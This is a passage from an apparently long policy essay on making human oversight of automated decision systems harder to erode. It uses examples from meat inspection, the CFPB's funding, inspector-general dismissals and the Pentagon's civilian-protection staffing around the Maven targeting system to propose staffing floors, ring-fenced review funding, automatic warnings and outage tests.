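Minimum staffing rules usually cover the operator's own employees, but a law can also make permission to operate depend on an outside inspector. US law requires government inspectors to examine livestock carcasses at slaughter, and a plant cannot sell meat across state lines without the official mark of inspection. If no inspector comes, the plant cannot lawfully slaughter animals for that market.

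Automatic spending cuts tested this arrangement in 2013, when they threatened to furlough every federal meat inspector for up to 15 days. The Department of Agriculture warned that thousands of plants would have to stop, with more than $10 billion in lost production. Meat companies, which might normally prefer less inspection, lobbied to keep the inspectors at work. Within weeks, Congress moved $55 million to the inspection service, which prevented the furloughs.

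The benefits agency could use the same rule. Its payment system would accept a suspension only if a qualified reviewer had signed it, and would accept at most 48 signatures per reviewer per day. If a budget cut left 20 reviewers, the system would accept at most 960 suspensions a day.

```
20 reviewers × 8 hours × 6 cases an hour = 960 suspensions a day
```

The model would still recommend 10,000 suspensions, but 9,040 of those payments would continue. At the earlier illustrative cost of $20 a case, the delay would cost the treasury up to about $180,000 on the first day. A reviewer on $70,000 a year costs about $280 per working day, and her 48 daily reviews avoid up to $960 in delay costs, so the treasury that cut the reviewers would have a financial reason to hire them back.

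Without the daily limit, the agency could get around the safeguard by speeding up reviews. At 20 seconds a case, those 20 reviewers could sign 28,800 suspensions a day. Poultry inspection shows that the danger is real. Under a system introduced in 2014, company employees sort the birds first, and a single government inspector at the end of the line may see 140 a minute, which leaves less than half a second for each. This satisfies the law, but it is very different from the check most people would imagine.

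The agency might also use its 960 reviews on people who are unlikely to complain. Choosing cases at random from the day's recommendations would prevent that, though the agency could reasonably want to review the largest suspected frauds first.

By the earlier fail-closed calculation, this rule suits the benefits agency but not a system that alerts nurses to sepsis. If the sepsis system's inspector is missing, a search for a substitute should begin while the alarms keep running.

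### Money from somewhere else

Oversight may last longer if its budget does not depend on people who object to its work. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, is funded by the Federal Reserve rather than through a yearly vote in Congress. The director requests the amount the bureau reasonably needs, up to a legal cap, and the Federal Reserve must provide it. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in May 2024.

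The design protected the bureau if Congress refused to fund it, but the bureau still relied on its director to request the money. In February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, requested no money for the next quarter, saying the bureau's reserves were sufficient, and told staff to stop most of their work. In April the bureau tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees. An employees' union and others sued, and court orders kept most employees in their jobs while the case continued.

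Congress then weakened the protection in July 2025 by cutting the cap on the bureau's funding from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. In November the administration argued that the Federal Reserve could not lawfully fund the bureau while running losses. A federal judge rejected that argument at the end of December, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million for the bureau.

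Protected funding gave the bureau time and its defenders a legal claim, but it did not keep the bureau working normally. A stronger design would transfer a fixed sum without a request and require the director to spend it on listed duties. A spending requirement matters at the Pentagon too. Congress provided $11.6 million for civilian protection in the 2026 fiscal year, about a sixth of the $72.8 million the Pentagon once estimated it would need. Just Security reports that it is unclear whether even this sum has gone to civilian protection.

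The benefits agency could tie funding for reviews to the number of recommendations its model makes. A ten-minute review by someone paid $280 a day costs about $6 in salary, so the programme could pay $6 into a review fund for each recommendation. An ombudsman, rather than the agency's director, would control the fund.

### A warning that sends itself

A law can also require officials to notify a legislature or court when oversight shrinks, but the official who must give notice is often the one whose conduct it would reveal. US law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without meeting this requirement. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors, partly because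 the president could give the notice and dismiss them again a month later.

A pending House bill on the Minab investigation has a similar weakness. According to The Straits Times, it would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee its final report within 30 days of completion. But the Pentagon decides when the report is complete. For months, officials have described it as nearly finished, while the department calls the investigation ongoing. A deadline counted from the date of the strike would be much harder to extend.

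Each night, the benefits agency's payroll and payment systems could automatically send two numbers to a legislative committee and to the tribunal that hears appeals: how many qualified reviewers worked that day and how many suspensions took effect. If a report failed to arrive, the committee and the tribunal would treat the agency as having fallen below its floor.

However, a warning helps only if someone acts on it. Members of Congress knew about the Pentagon's cuts long before the inspector general reported, because journalists had covered them since the spring of 2025. Congress kept both laws in force and provided some money, yet the staff did not return. A legislature may be too divided or too busy to respond to a warning. It would be better to send the warning to the tribunal if the law required the tribunal to reverse any suspension made while the agency was below its floor. People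 appealing a suspension could then rely on the warning.

### A full office that nobody listens to

A defence official quoted by The Intercept thinks Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined the civilian protection centre even if it had been fully staffed and funded. Some evidence supports this. A current official said the centre was "boxed out" when it tried to examine US strikes in Yemen, and its remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. If the 31 lost posts had been refilled, commanders could have ignored the extra advice.

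The objection is right about offices that only advise, but it applies less to the meat inspector, whose approval a plant needs before it can sell anything, or the licensed operator, who can shut a reactor down. Ignoring either one stops the activity or visibly breaks the law. A minimum staffing requirement for civilian protection would therefore need to give the staff similar authority. For example, Maven could keep a building off the approved target list until a reviewer outside the strike-planning team had confirmed its current use from recent evidence.

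According to ProPublica, critics of the programme argue that the laws of war and existing targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that extra oversight could have a "chilling effect" on commanders who need to adapt quickly. Time is also a serious constraint. Ten reviewers checking 1,000 targets in a single 12-hour shift would have about seven minutes for each target, and one reviewer working alone would have 43 seconds.

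But staff can check most buildings before a war begins. Over eight weeks, ten people working 40 hours a week could spend more than three hours on each of those 1,000 targets. Former officials told ProPublica that under the old programme, planning for civilian protection in Iran would have started months before the strikes. A commander would need a recorded override to strike a missile launcher that appears without warning. The power to block would then apply mainly to fixed sites like the one in Minab, where a one-day delay usually does the least harm.

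A government can still repeal the authority, dismiss the reviewer or appoint one who approves everything. Each is more visible than leaving a memo unread, and a fixed term would make the reviewer harder to dismiss.

### Can software replace the missing people?

After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Such software could be valuable because it can recheck every target each night, which no team of ten could do. With access to the disconnected system, it might have found the analyst's note from 2019.

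It could also increase automation bias, since some personnel already expected Maven to catch outdated information before Palantir had built these functions.

If an assistant really cuts the work of an assessment by 97%, a ten-person team could produce about 33 times as many assessments, or one person could produce more than the whole team did before. Someone who cares about civilians will want to keep the team and try to examine every target, but someone with a budget to cut will want to remove the other nine posts. Nothing in the inspector general's report suggests that the centre's assistant prompted the Pentagon's cuts, but a figure like 97% would make further cuts easier to defend.

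Cutting the nine posts also removes much of the staff's capacity to do what the software can't: notice that its data are out of date, argue with a commander, and carry on when the system fails. When a team shrinks to one person, nobody can cover her holidays, and she may lose the skill to work without the assistant if she relies on it every day.

Nuclear regulation offers a way to lower a staffing minimum without abandoning it. NuScale designed a plant in which up to 12 small reactors share one control room. The usual rule would have required at least 12 operators at the controls. Before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved a minimum of three in 2021, NuScale had to show that a smaller crew could handle the plant, including in simulator tests. At the Pentagon's centre, by contrast, the staff left while the assistant was still a prototype.

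The benefits agency could follow the same order. Before it cut any reviewers, it would have to show that a smaller team with the software caught at least as many planted errors as the full team did without it. The test should include days when the software is switched off without warning. If the smaller team failed on those days, the agency would either keep enough trained people to cover an outage or stop suspensions until the software returned.

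Researchers do not yet know whether automation generally leads to staff cuts that weaken oversight. They could study this by randomly dividing 60 benefits offices into three groups. The first would get no assistant, the second would get the assistant and let managers cut reviewers, and the third would get the assistant but keep the number of reviewers fixed for three years. The researchers would count the remaining reviewer posts after each budget and measure how many planted errors each office caught, both with the assistant running and during unannounced outages. With 20 offices per group, only large differences would be clear. If offices that were free to cut reviewers did so but still caught as many errors, including during outages, legislatures could safely lower minimum staffing levels. If they caught fewer, an agency should have to accept a fixed minimum number of reviewers before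 it installs the assistant.
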